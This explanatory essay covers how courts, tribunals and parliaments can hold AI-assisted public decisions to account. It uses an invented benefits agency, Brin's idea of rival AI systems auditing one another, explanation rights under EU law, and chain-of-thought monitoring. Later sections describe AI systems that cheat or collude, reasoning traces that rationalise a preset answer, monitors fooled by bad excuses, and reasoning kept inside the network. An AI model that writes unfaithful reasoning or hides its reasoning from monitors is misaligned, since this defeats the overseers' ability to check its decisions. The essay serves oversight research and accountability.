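# AI reasoning transparency and audits between rival AI systems as tools of democratic accountability

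## What holding an AI-assisted decision to account requires

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, where police patrol and which buildings a fire inspector visits first. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) lists further examples from sentencing, school staffing, health care and immigration. Private companies often build these systems, and two proposals aim to keep both the company and the public body answerable for the results. Under the first, reasoning transparency, an AI system writes out the reasoning behind its output so that people can examine and dispute it. Under the second, AI systems from competing developers audit one another and report the faults they find. A court, ombudsman, regulator or parliamentary committee that relies on either method has to know what it contributes to accountability and what people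 and institutions must still do themselves.

### Actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the word's everyday political use, which can cover almost anything good about a government, and it can be checked against the facts. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a minister or the electorate. Most public bodies answer to several forums at once, and each forum applies its own standard. A court asks whether a decision was lawful, while an audit office may ask whether the policy was worth the money.

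The relation has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, what procedure it followed and what the outcome was. Then the forum questions the actor about its conduct and any gaps in the information. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a disciplinary measure, an order to pay damages, resignation or bad publicity. Bovens required only that consequences be possible. He avoided the word "sanctions" because it would have excluded ombudsmen. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still obtains redress, because parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency.

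Transparency supplies part of the first stage. If an agency publishes its software, or a log of everything the software wrote, nobody in particular has to read it, and the agency has no duty to answer anyone who does. The agency also chooses what to release, which may not be what a forum needs for its own question. Bovens therefore treated open government as only a prerequisite of accountability. Later work on algorithms mostly agrees. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the view that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but do not amount to it by themselves. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies a similar test to record-keeping, arguing that records support accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum.

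A Wisconsin sentencing case that Busuioc recounts shows how accountability can fail even after people learn that a program informed a decision. The trial judge referred to a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The defendant and the court both knew of the score, but neither could find out how COMPAS had reached it because the company kept its method a trade secret. The defendant was sentenced to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision, and the state's supreme court nevertheless found no breach of due process.

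### An invented case: the benefits agency

In a hypothetical case, a national benefits agency buys a language model from a private company. The model reads claimants' files, which contain income declarations, letters and records from other offices. It recommends stopping payments in 10,000 cases a year, and a caseworker confirms or rejects each recommendation. One claimant who has lost her payments wants the decision overturned, while a parliamentary committee wants to know whether the system is sound.

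Evidence of how often a system errs can be nearly useless for judging a single decision, and the reverse is also true. If 2% of the 10,000 recommendations made each year are wrong, 200 people stand to lose money they are owed. The committee can act on that figure, but it does not show the claimant whether she is one of the 200. Her file may contain a plain mistake, such as a one-off payment that the model treated as a monthly wage, but the committee could learn little about the other 9,999 cases from that mistake alone.

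The claimant and the committee also need different checks if they do not trust the agency. A tribunal that hears the claimant's appeal can compare the agency's reasons with the original documents in her file. The committee needs a random sample of cases drawn by someone other than the agency. The sample should include files in which the model recommended no change, because otherwise the committee cannot tell whether the model treats similar claimants alike.

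### Models, chains of thought, monitors and audits

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and use a training procedure to alter them until the program predicts well across an enormous body of writing. Further training makes it follow instructions. So nobody at the invented company wrote the rule that the model applies to a claimant's file. Busuioc likewise points out that learning algorithms in general find their own patterns in data, and that those patterns may mean nothing to people, including the designer.

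Many language models write a chain of thought, which is text produced as they work towards an answer, before or between their visible outputs. In the invented case, this text might include a statement that deposits in a claimant's account exceed the income limit, followed by a discussion of whether an exemption applies. The company may show the text in full, show a summary or hide it. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the text, which looks like an official's working notes, matches the computation that produced the recommendation.

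A monitor is a program, often a second language model, that reads another system's chain of thought or watches its actions and flags what looks wrong. It typically runs while the system is working, so the benefits agency could have one check every file. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of audits as identifying risks and improving transparency. People can carry out an audit with ordinary software or give part of the job to an AI system, which is then called the auditor model. The system it examines is the audited model.

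What an auditor can establish depends on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish four main kinds, which the table sets out with examples from the invented case.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A possible use in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's nationality, and compare the recommendations |
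| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible words | See how close the model came to the opposite recommendation |
| White-box | The weights, the internal values computed for each input, and freedom to retrain the model | Search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, and look inside for what drives a recommendation |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, details of deployment, results of internal tests | Check whether the training data contained the agency's own past errors |

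Logs of past cases fit best in the last row, but the agency may hold them rather than the company, so a committee should ask both.

Black-box testing is the weakest of these for examining the model itself, but it is still valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that rules should require, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and auditors can repeat the queries at will. Casper and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the fault. These objections are compatible with requiring black-box testing as a minimum.

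A forum that receives an audit report should find out what access the auditors had before reading their verdict. A finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence from an auditor who could only submit test files than from one who also examined the weights and the training data. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that voluntary external audits of leading proprietary systems had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access. A report from that period that does not mention access probably relied on black-box access too.

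### Who has to answer

Two organisations owe an account for the stopped payments, and each can blame the other. The agency chose and deployed the model and made the decisions. The company designed the model and knows, or should know, how it fails. A caseworker can add that she only followed the model's recommendation. Bovens called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider struggles to say who should answer for it. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account, so that the forum need not trace each person's part. Courts often do this. It works less well when the contributors work for two organisations linked by a contract, and a forum would do well to obtain that contract early.

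The agency cannot pass on its share of the responsibility. Busuioc argues that the administration keeps the duty to give reasons for its decisions, so managers should buy only tools that let them fulfil it. She also argues that a forum must examine both how the system reached its output and what the official then did with it. People tend to over-rely on automated advice (automation bias), so an official's signature is weak evidence that they judged the case themselves. In the invented agency, reviewing 10,000 files at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one official's working year. If the caseworkers reject almost none of the recommendations, the model may be excellent or the review may be a formality. The committee can find out which by having outsiders decide a sample of the confirmed cases without seeing the model's recommendations.

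The company's share is easier to overlook. Designers of a model that recommends stopping payments must choose how many wrongful stoppages to accept to prevent one wrongful payment. This choice is political, and Busuioc observes that the designers who make it are in effect making policy. Yet voters cannot remove them. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024), a review across several disciplines, notes that public bodies often outsource development to companies that lack political accountability. A parliament can still hold the company to account through regulation, public contract terms or, where the law allows, a summons to give evidence.

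The people harmed by a decision are often neither the actor nor the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party to the relationship, with courts often arbitrating when people contest a harm. The public can receive an account directly, through published information, or indirectly, through auditors who see what the public may not. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that either route can achieve public accountability. The indirect route matters most where files are confidential, as benefit files are, but it requires the public to trust the auditor instead of the agency.

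The model itself is not on this list of actors. An official who wrongly stops payments can lose her post, pay a fine or be named in a newspaper, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care. A language model has no salary, licence or office that a court could take away. The company can retrain or withdraw it, but that amounts to repairing or scrapping a product, and the company and its customer bear the cost. It is also hard to say what one would punish, since many copies of the same weights can run at once.

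Busuioc rested her version of this point partly on the fact that algorithms had not become conscious or reached human-level intelligence. That basis seems fragile, but the argument from consequences doesn't need it, because even a far more capable model would own nothing that a forum could confiscate. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?* says that machines might track responsibility but cannot own it. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* records contrary proposals to hold AI systems themselves accountable as they take on more critical tasks, though it concludes that accountability generally falls back on the people and organisations behind them. Holding the system itself to account would first require giving it a lasting identity and something to lose, which one well-known proposal tries to do.

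### Brin's argument for reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained as a physicist, has argued for about a decade that AI systems should police one another. He calls the principle reciprocal accountability, in which powerful parties restrain each other because each gains from exposing the rest. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* contains an early version of the argument, and WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* contains a fuller one. Brin restated it in a short essay in January 2026 (Brin, 2026) and at book length in *AIlien Minds* that March (Brin, 2026). The argument has four premises.

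1. Rivals, more than rules or moral teaching, have kept powerful people in check.
2. People will be too slow to catch AI systems that cheat.
3. Other AI systems will be quick and capable enough to catch them.
4. They will do so if they are separate individuals, of roughly equal strength, with something to gain from it.

From these he concludes that people should have AI systems compete to detect and denounce misconduct, and that this could keep working even as the systems become too advanced for people to understand.

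The first premise is historical. Brin argues that preachers and lawgivers urged kings and lords to behave for thousands of years with little success, and that things improved when societies set elites against each other in arenas with rules, such as markets, democracy, science, courts and sport. He concedes that the method never worked perfectly and that cheats always threaten it. For the premise to support his argument, rivalry itself must have restrained elites, rather than the laws, elections and free press that came with it, and the lesson must carry over from people to software. Bovens describes a related tradition, from Locke and Montesquieu to the American Federalists, in which the rivals are public institutions with the power to demand an account, and Brin's version needs some counterpart to that power.

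Whether people are too slow depends on the kind of wrong. A trading program can do its damage in seconds, but a benefit decision sits in a file for months, so a tribunal has time to read it. For the second premise to hold in the invented agency, there would have to be an obstacle besides speed, such as the number of files, a pattern of unfairness that shows up only across thousands of them, or a deception too subtle for a human reader to detect. Human investigators would also have to remain outmatched even with ordinary software and good samples.

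Brin supports the third premise by remarking that "the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched." An auditor model must be able to recognise a fault and have access to the information that would reveal it. It must also not make the same mistakes on the same cases as the audited model, and whether rival companies' models meet this condition will have to be settled by evidence. Finally, someone must be able to tell a correct accusation from a false one, because otherwise the people in charge will know only that the two models disagree.

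The fourth premise is the most demanding. Brin wants each advanced system to have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", an identifying core that stays in one particular piece of computer memory. Customers and rival systems could query the kernel to confirm which system they are dealing with, and refuse to do business with any system that lacks one. He prefers a physical anchor to an identity code because he expects clever systems to forge codes. Lesser systems would need a stronger system to vouch for them. In the Techstrong TV interview *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he called for every AI agent to have a unique digital licence. He suggests rewarding whistle-blowing with more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources.

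For audits between rival AI systems to work, a system must not be able to shed its identity by copying itself, and no competitor can be so strong that the others cannot challenge it. The rewards must also change how the systems behave. Accurate reports must earn a larger reward than silence, collusion or invented accusations, so somebody has to check the reports before rewarding them. Brin himself describes independence, rough equality and the right incentives as difficult to set up.

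Brin leaves open who would judge the accusations and explicitly declines to define the courtroom procedure. In Bovens's terms, Brin's rival AI systems have a horizontal relation, in which equals hold each other accountable. They can inform on each other and impose a consequence of sorts by refusing to deal with each other. But a rival model that finds an error in the hypothetical claimant's file has no authority to restore her payments, so its finding has to reach a tribunal that can order the agency to pay.

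## Deciding which reasons to demand

A tribunal that can restore a claimant's payments, or a committee that can question a minister, first has to decide what kind of explanation to ask for. If it asks only for "an explanation", the agency will give whichever kind suits the agency. When a public body uses a language model, there are four main kinds of explanation.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. In the invented benefits case, the agency might tell the claimant that her payments would have continued if her recorded monthly income had been €150 lower. Disclosure of the model's workings covers its design, its training data and the influence of each input on the result. The model's stated reasoning is the text it wrote while processing her file. A system-level justification is a public defence of the whole decision system, in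 which officials explain its purpose, whom it benefits and burdens, and why they consider that fair.

| Explanation | Who can use it | What it lets them challenge | How to check it without trusting the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The claimant and her adviser | A wrong fact in her file, but seldom the rule itself | Run the same version of the model on the altered file |
| Disclosure of workings | Technical experts and regulators | Bias, or faults in the design and training data | Give an independent expert access to the model and data |
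| Stated reasoning for one case | The claimant, the caseworker and a tribunal | A misread document or a misapplied rule | Compare each claim about the file with the original documents |
| System-level justification | Parliament, the press, voters and groups of claimants | The system's purpose, its error rates and who bears the errors | Recalculate the figures from a random sample of cases |

A counterfactual is unusually easy to test. Anyone who can run the model can lower the income figure by €150 and see whether the recommendation changes, though they should repeat the test because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The stated reasoning can also be partly checked. If it puts the claimant's wages at €1,900 a month, anyone with her payslips can check that figure, whether or not the reasoning reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

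### Pamuk's argument for justifying the whole system

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, judges explanations by how they change the balance of power between citizens, officials and AI experts. She begins with counterfactual explanations, which are easy to understand and which an agency can produce without opening up its data or its model. Their defenders add that they give people "recourse", a way to obtain a better decision. Pamuk agrees that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but objects that they have to take it on authority. They learn neither the reasons for the rule nor whether the procedure is reliable, so they can decide only whether to comply.

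Most decisions also have several possible counterfactuals. A claimant might have kept her payments with a lower income, smaller savings or another child in the household. Existing methods typically produce only a few, and some of the best-performing produce just one, so their designers influence which change the state suggests to the claimant. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that sets conditions parents must meet to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents could hardly refuse, whereas they could argue with a human social worker who made the same demands. Parents who comply also make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, and the system becomes harder to reform.

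Disclosure has a different weakness, which is that it depends on experts. Complex models are too hard to read directly, so experts commonly build a simpler surrogate model that imitates the original and indicates which inputs counted most. The surrogate is an approximation, and its builders decide which parts of the original to represent closely. Most people can't interpret the results without help. Agencies often don't understand their own systems either, so they hire experts from AI developers, often the same companies that designed the tools. Pamuk points out that these experts also make moral judgments, for example about what counts as bias, although the public has no established way to hold them to account. She still sees some value in disclosure but thinks other mechanisms are needed to check the experts' power.

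The EU's AI Act illustrates part of Pamuk's concern. Article 13, which she quotes, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, so in the invented case the agency would receive this information and the claimant would not.

Pamuk concludes that the public needs explanations that ordinary people can follow (intelligible), that justify the system by some standard of what is right or fair rather than only describing causes (normative), and that cover the whole system, including its data, algorithm, decision rule, staff and outcomes (systemic). She would have officials explain why the system pursues its chosen target, how well its developers trained it to do so, and how it distributes advantages and disadvantages. In her view, adopting such a system resembles adopting a new policy,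 so citizens should judge it by political standards as well as by existing law. Officials would have to defend it in places such as legislatures and public hearings, where they could face sanctions.

An invented example shows the kind of choice they would have to defend. Suppose the benefits agency's model recommends stopping payments in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 200 of them. With a stricter threshold, it would recommend 8,000 stoppages and be wrong in 80. The stricter threshold would spare 120 people a wrongful stoppage, but 1,880 people who were not entitled to payments would keep them, or about 16 for each person spared. Technical documents can supply these numbers, but the numbers don't determine which threshold is better, so a minister has to choose one and explain why.

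### Testing the argument on three public systems

In March 2025, the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show students the evidence against them or explain how it was using the tool.

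She then works out what each kind of explanation would have provided. A student given a counterfactual might learn that deleting certain phrases would have saved her visa, and other students would learn to censor themselves. Disclosure might produce a list of phrases that strongly influenced the decisions, perhaps including verses from the Quran. Readers might suspect bias but be unable to establish it. A system-level justification would have to cover how officials defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used to train the tool, and how they weighed mistaken revocations against missed cases. This comparison is a thought experiment, since the government published none of the three. It gives a court or legislature good questions to ask, but it cannot show that the answers would have changed the policy.

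In the case of the UK's A-level algorithm, the government did explain its choices. It cancelled these school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to assign grades based on each school's past results, students' rankings within their school and past exam results in the subject. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. Ministers explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past averages. According to Pamuk, this let the public connect the unequal results to particular choices and to the people who had made them. Protests followed, and both the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. The algorithm did not use machine learning, and Pamuk holds that it broke no law.

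The case supports her claim that a system can be lawful and still indefensible to the public, but it is weaker evidence that the justification caused the outcome. The students received their grades together, had an expected grade to compare them with, and could easily find others who had lost out, so they might well have protested even if no one had mentioned grade inflation. People who lose benefits get separate letters at different times and may never meet, so they depend much more on someone publishing the overall pattern.

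The child-welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about its Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses public records, including health, homelessness and jail data, to estimate a child's risk of maltreatment. Call screeners combine this estimate with their own judgment when deciding whether to order an investigation. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the staff.

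Researchers still disagree about the tool. Pamuk reports that its designers found it had reduced racial bias, and that the commissioned impact evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and concluded that only the screeners' distrust of the tool had reduced them. Another critic argued that it discriminates against poor families. According to Pamuk, the disagreement persists partly because county officials did not publicly defend their goals and compromises in a forum that the affected families could reach.

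Such a defence would help, because evaluators could measure the tool against a standard that the county had publicly accepted. But part of the dispute, such as whether predictions differ by race, is factual. Officials can't settle that part by explaining their values, and most citizens can't check the statistics themselves. The public would therefore need experts to test a system-level justification, which is the dependence that Pamuk criticises. A forum can reduce the problem by choosing its own experts and giving them the case data.

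### The claimant who wants her own decision reversed

A defence of the system's aims would do little for the claimant in the invented case, because her tribunal has to decide whether she exceeded the legal income limit. Pamuk distinguishes political accountability from "forensic" accountability, which measures conduct against settled rules, and considers the forensic kind appropriate where an agency simply applies existing law to individual cases. She also treats political scrutiny as a supplement to court challenges. Pamuk's argument is therefore about what the public needs, and the claimant can still insist on an explanation of her own case.

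A counterfactual may also serve that claimant better than Pamuk suggests. Suppose the agency tells her that her payments would have continued if her monthly income had been €150 lower, and shows her the income figure the model used. She can then see that the model counted a one-off payment as a monthly wage and challenge the mistake. Without the recorded figure, she might conclude that she has to earn less, which is the kind of obedience that worries Pamuk. A claimant should therefore ask for both the counterfactual and the recorded facts.

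The philosophical grounds for owing people explanations also support demanding reasons for individual decisions. As Pamuk describes it, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to individuals. If an agency owes reasons to each person whose payments it stops, it cannot meet that obligation by publishing a general defence of its system. Pamuk acknowledges that she departs from Vredenburgh by focusing on the system, but her case for system-level justification does not refute the individual right.

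Seth Lazar, another philosopher, argues that explanations are necessary to make the power of AI systems legitimate. In Pamuk's account, Lazar's requirements include clear and accessible rules, non-discrimination and proper authorisation. She replies that the A-level algorithm met these requirements and the public still rejected it as unjust. This is a good objection to treating the requirements as sufficient, but they are still necessary. An agency that stops payments without legal authority should lose in court even if voters like the policy.

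Another reason to keep the individual right is that a majority may fail to recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group, as Cohen and Suzor (2024) warn in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. In the invented case, 200 people a year lose money they are owed, and the other voters may not notice or care. If the agency had to explain and correct only what political standards required, these people would depend on the majority's sympathy.

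### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives the claimant part of what she needs. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would probably rely on legal authorisation. The authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards, and the claimant's adviser would look there for her right to a human review. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

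The agency may reply that its decisions are not solely automated because a caseworker signs each one. The EU's top court interpreted "automated decision" broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. The benefits case is different because there is no contract and the caseworker works for the agency that decides. A claimant could still argue by analogy that an agency draws strongly on its model if caseworkers confirm 99% of the recommendations after a minute's reading. She would need the confirmation rate and the time spent on each file to make this argument.

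In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more.

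The court ruled that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Austrian court could, however, accept a counterfactual explanation, in which the company told her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company had given her a different result from the one it actually used, it also had to explain how it reached the one it used. The ruling is thus consistent with Pamuk's view that technical detail alone does not help the person affected, but it gives that person no right to a defence of the whole system.

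The word "actually" matters when an agency uses a language model, because a fluent explanation that the model composes after the decision meets the court's standard only if it describes the procedure that produced the result. The Vienna court that referred the case had worried that a company could satisfy a right to information by supplying false information. The Vienna court's expert proposed giving the customer the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the explanation was consistent with the scores.

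The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that package as a general requirement, but it ruled that a company invoking trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A European court that obtains the protected material can compare it with the company's explanation, which the claimant could not do alone. The judge in the Wisconsin sentencing case had no such access to COMPAS.

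### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The EU AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). A person can require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, so the decision need not be solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers fields such as access to essential services, which would include a system that recommends stopping benefits.

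The right in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the article unamended and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and main duties for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

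The claimant may still be unable to use the right for years. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until then. A claimant could reply that Annex III lists the system used in her case and that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86. The amended Act does not expressly resolve this.

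The rules for older systems may be a greater obstacle. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the European Parliament and Council set a final compliance date of 2 August 2030, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows. Read literally, this could exempt the invented agency from Article 86 until 2030 if it already uses the model and the company doesn't significantly change the design. A forum should therefore ask when the system entered service and obtain a record of later changes.

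People may also not know that an AI system was used in their case. Article 26(11) requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell affected people about that use, but it is in the postponed sections. For now, a claimant who suspects that an AI system was involved should ask the agency directly and rely mainly on the GDPR and on national law about reasons for official decisions.

### What to request in the invented case

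The claimant needs material that shows whether the agency got her case wrong. Her request should cover:

- her complete file as the model received it, including the income figure it used and the source of that figure;
- the model's recommendation and any reasoning text that the agency or company saved at the time;
- the legal rule applied, the caseworker's own reasons, and a record of what the caseworker checked;
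- the smallest changes to the recorded facts that would have reversed the recommendation, with the method used to find them;
- an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

She should ask for the recorded facts first, because a mistake in them may win the appeal without any technical evidence. If the tribunal finds that the supposed monthly wage was a one-off payment, it does not need to understand the model to restore her benefits. If the agency cites trade secrecy, she can ask it to give the information to the data-protection authority or the court. She should file her appeal by the deadline even if the explanation has not arrived.

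The committee should start by asking the minister for a written defence of the system, followed by a public hearing. The defence should state what the agency wanted the model to achieve, which alternatives it considered, who chose the threshold for recommending a stoppage, and how many wrongful stoppages they accepted to prevent improper payments. It should give actual error rates for different groups of claimants and compare them with the results of the earlier procedure. Without that comparison, the committee can't tell whether the model introduced an unfair pattern or inherited one.

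The committee also needs a way to dispute the answers. Cohen and Suzor, who write mainly about private AI companies, identify three conditions for public challenge: people can organise, power is separated, and the public has access to independent information. In the invented case, the committee could ask the agency to tell every affected claimant that it used a model, which would help them find one another and compare their letters. It could choose a statistician to recalculate the error rates from case records, and invite claimants' groups to question the minister's account at the hearing. Technical disclosure should go to that statistician and other independent experts, with a specific question to answer, such as whether the model treats irregular earnings as regular wages.

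## Getting the reasoning on record in readable form

The benefits claimant can obtain the model's reasoning only if someone saved it when the model processed her file. A language model does not store how it reached a recommendation, and if the agency runs it again on the same file, it may produce different reasoning. The agency and the company therefore have to decide what to save before the model processes its first case.

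### Five records of one decision

The fullest record in words is the unedited chain of thought. Suppose the one in the invented case includes a large deposit in March, the possibility that it was back pay, and a letter about arrears, and then counts the deposit as a monthly wage because it came from the claimant's employer. A tribunal member who reads this would know to look for the letter about arrears.

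The company may instead release a summary written by a second model, such as "The claimant's income exceeded the limit." This summary matches the trace but omits the doubt about back pay, which she needs for her appeal. Summaries tend to leave out hesitations, rejected alternatives and small slips. They also read smoothly even when the original was nearly unreadable, so nobody can judge a trace's legibility from its summary.

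If, a month later, a caseworker gives the model the file and the outcome and asks for reasons, the model writes a new explanation. That explanation may cite facts that weren't in the original reasoning, or leave out the mistake that decided the case. It could help the agency draft a letter, but a tribunal shouldn't accept it as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

A log of actions records what the model did besides writing text, including tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, such as a request to a database. In the invented case, an investigator could see from the log that the model opened the bank statement but never the arrears letter. The log doesn't record the model's reasons, but the database usually keeps its own log of requests, so the investigator can compare the two without relying on the model's account.

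Activations are the internal values that the model computes for each input. They are closer to the computation than any text, but they are only numbers, and specialists need further tools to interpret them. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, at two bytes per value, would produce 2 megabytes of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), or 20 gigabytes for a case of 10,000 tokens. Nobody has to store all this. Anyone with the weights, the exact input and the raw trace (not just a summary of it) can run the text through the model again and recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

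### Who can read the raw text

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning. It rated all three as giving outsiders only partial access to raw traces and to details of how the models are built. A partial rating can mean that a developer provides summaries where a reviewer would need the full text.

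Developers have made exceptions for selected evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw chains of thought from the companies in a pilot risk assessment, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has written that it may grant access to raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific assurance goal. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to give external evaluators information about a model's design if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it warned of leaks. These statements leave the decision with the developer and give tribunals no right of access.

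The developers themselves can read much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes monitoring the full record of the model's internal work, including its chains of thought, and says that OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Yet OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, excludes requests made through Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces, from this monitoring. The two statements may be compatible, but a public body that relies on the monitoring should get written confirmation that it covers the interface its supplier uses.

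Davies and Bearman give two legitimate reasons for withholding raw traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, rather than publishing the traces. Both reasons are weak when a tribunal asks for one trace about a benefits claim. A competitor would learn little from a single trace, and one about a benefits claim is unlikely to contain dangerous information. The concern about competitors is stronger when a parliamentary committee wants thousands of traces, but the committee's experts could read those at a secure site.

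An agency can avoid most of this dispute by running a model with published weights on its own computers, where the agency can save every word the model writes. Such a model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, so the agency would have to test whether it handles benefit files well enough.

### Five links and a partial audit

A saved reasoning trace is useful for oversight only under certain conditions. Davies and Bearman list five, ordered so that a failure of one undermines those after it. They propose an indicator for each condition and recommend that developers publish all five indicators with every major model.

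| Condition | One way it can fail | Indicator | Disclosure by all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists as text, and the model needs it for complex work | The model does more of its reasoning internally | Outside access to raw traces and details of the model's design | Partial |
| People can read it | The wording drifts into shorthand | Naturalness: a legibility score | Partial |
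| It is faithful | The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Scores on a set of faithfulness tests | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor accepts a bad excuse in the trace | Detection: the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| It adds to what actions alone show | A monitor does equally well without the reasoning | Uplift: the improvement from reading it | Full |

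If a monitor finds 60 of 100 planted faults from the action log alone and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. An uplift near zero could mean that the reasoning traces are poor or that the action log already shows enough to find the faults.

The audit covered system cards and published research up to mid-October 2026. No developer reported all five indicators, but for each indicator, at least one developer had reported something. Davies and Bearman take this as evidence that publishing all five is feasible. That seems fair for the kind of information involved, but the developers measured it so differently that their figures are hard to compare.

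Uplift is the only indicator with full disclosure, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether a third party could verify the result without trusting the developer. Uplift scored 2 on this, the lowest of any indicator they selected, while access to the traces scored 5. A regulator who sees three complete sets of uplift figures should therefore ask who ran the tests and whether anyone else has repeated them. The scores are rough, because an earlier version's lead author assigned them, a co-author reviewed them, and the scale defined only 1 and 5.

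### Reasoning that stays inside the network

Auditors can't read a model's reasoning if the model reaches its answer without writing that reasoning down. Most language models use a design called a transformer, which passes the text through a fixed stack of layers to choose each token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to continue it in writing, reading its earlier tokens and building on them. Some of the work on long problems therefore appears in the text.

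A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its internal values through some of the same layers several times before it chooses the next token. A hypothetical model with 100 layers that runs all of them eight times can perform 800 sequential layer computations without writing anything. It may still produce a chain of thought, but it relies less on that text for its reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe opaque serial depth as the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed that developers report this measure and that outsiders verify it.

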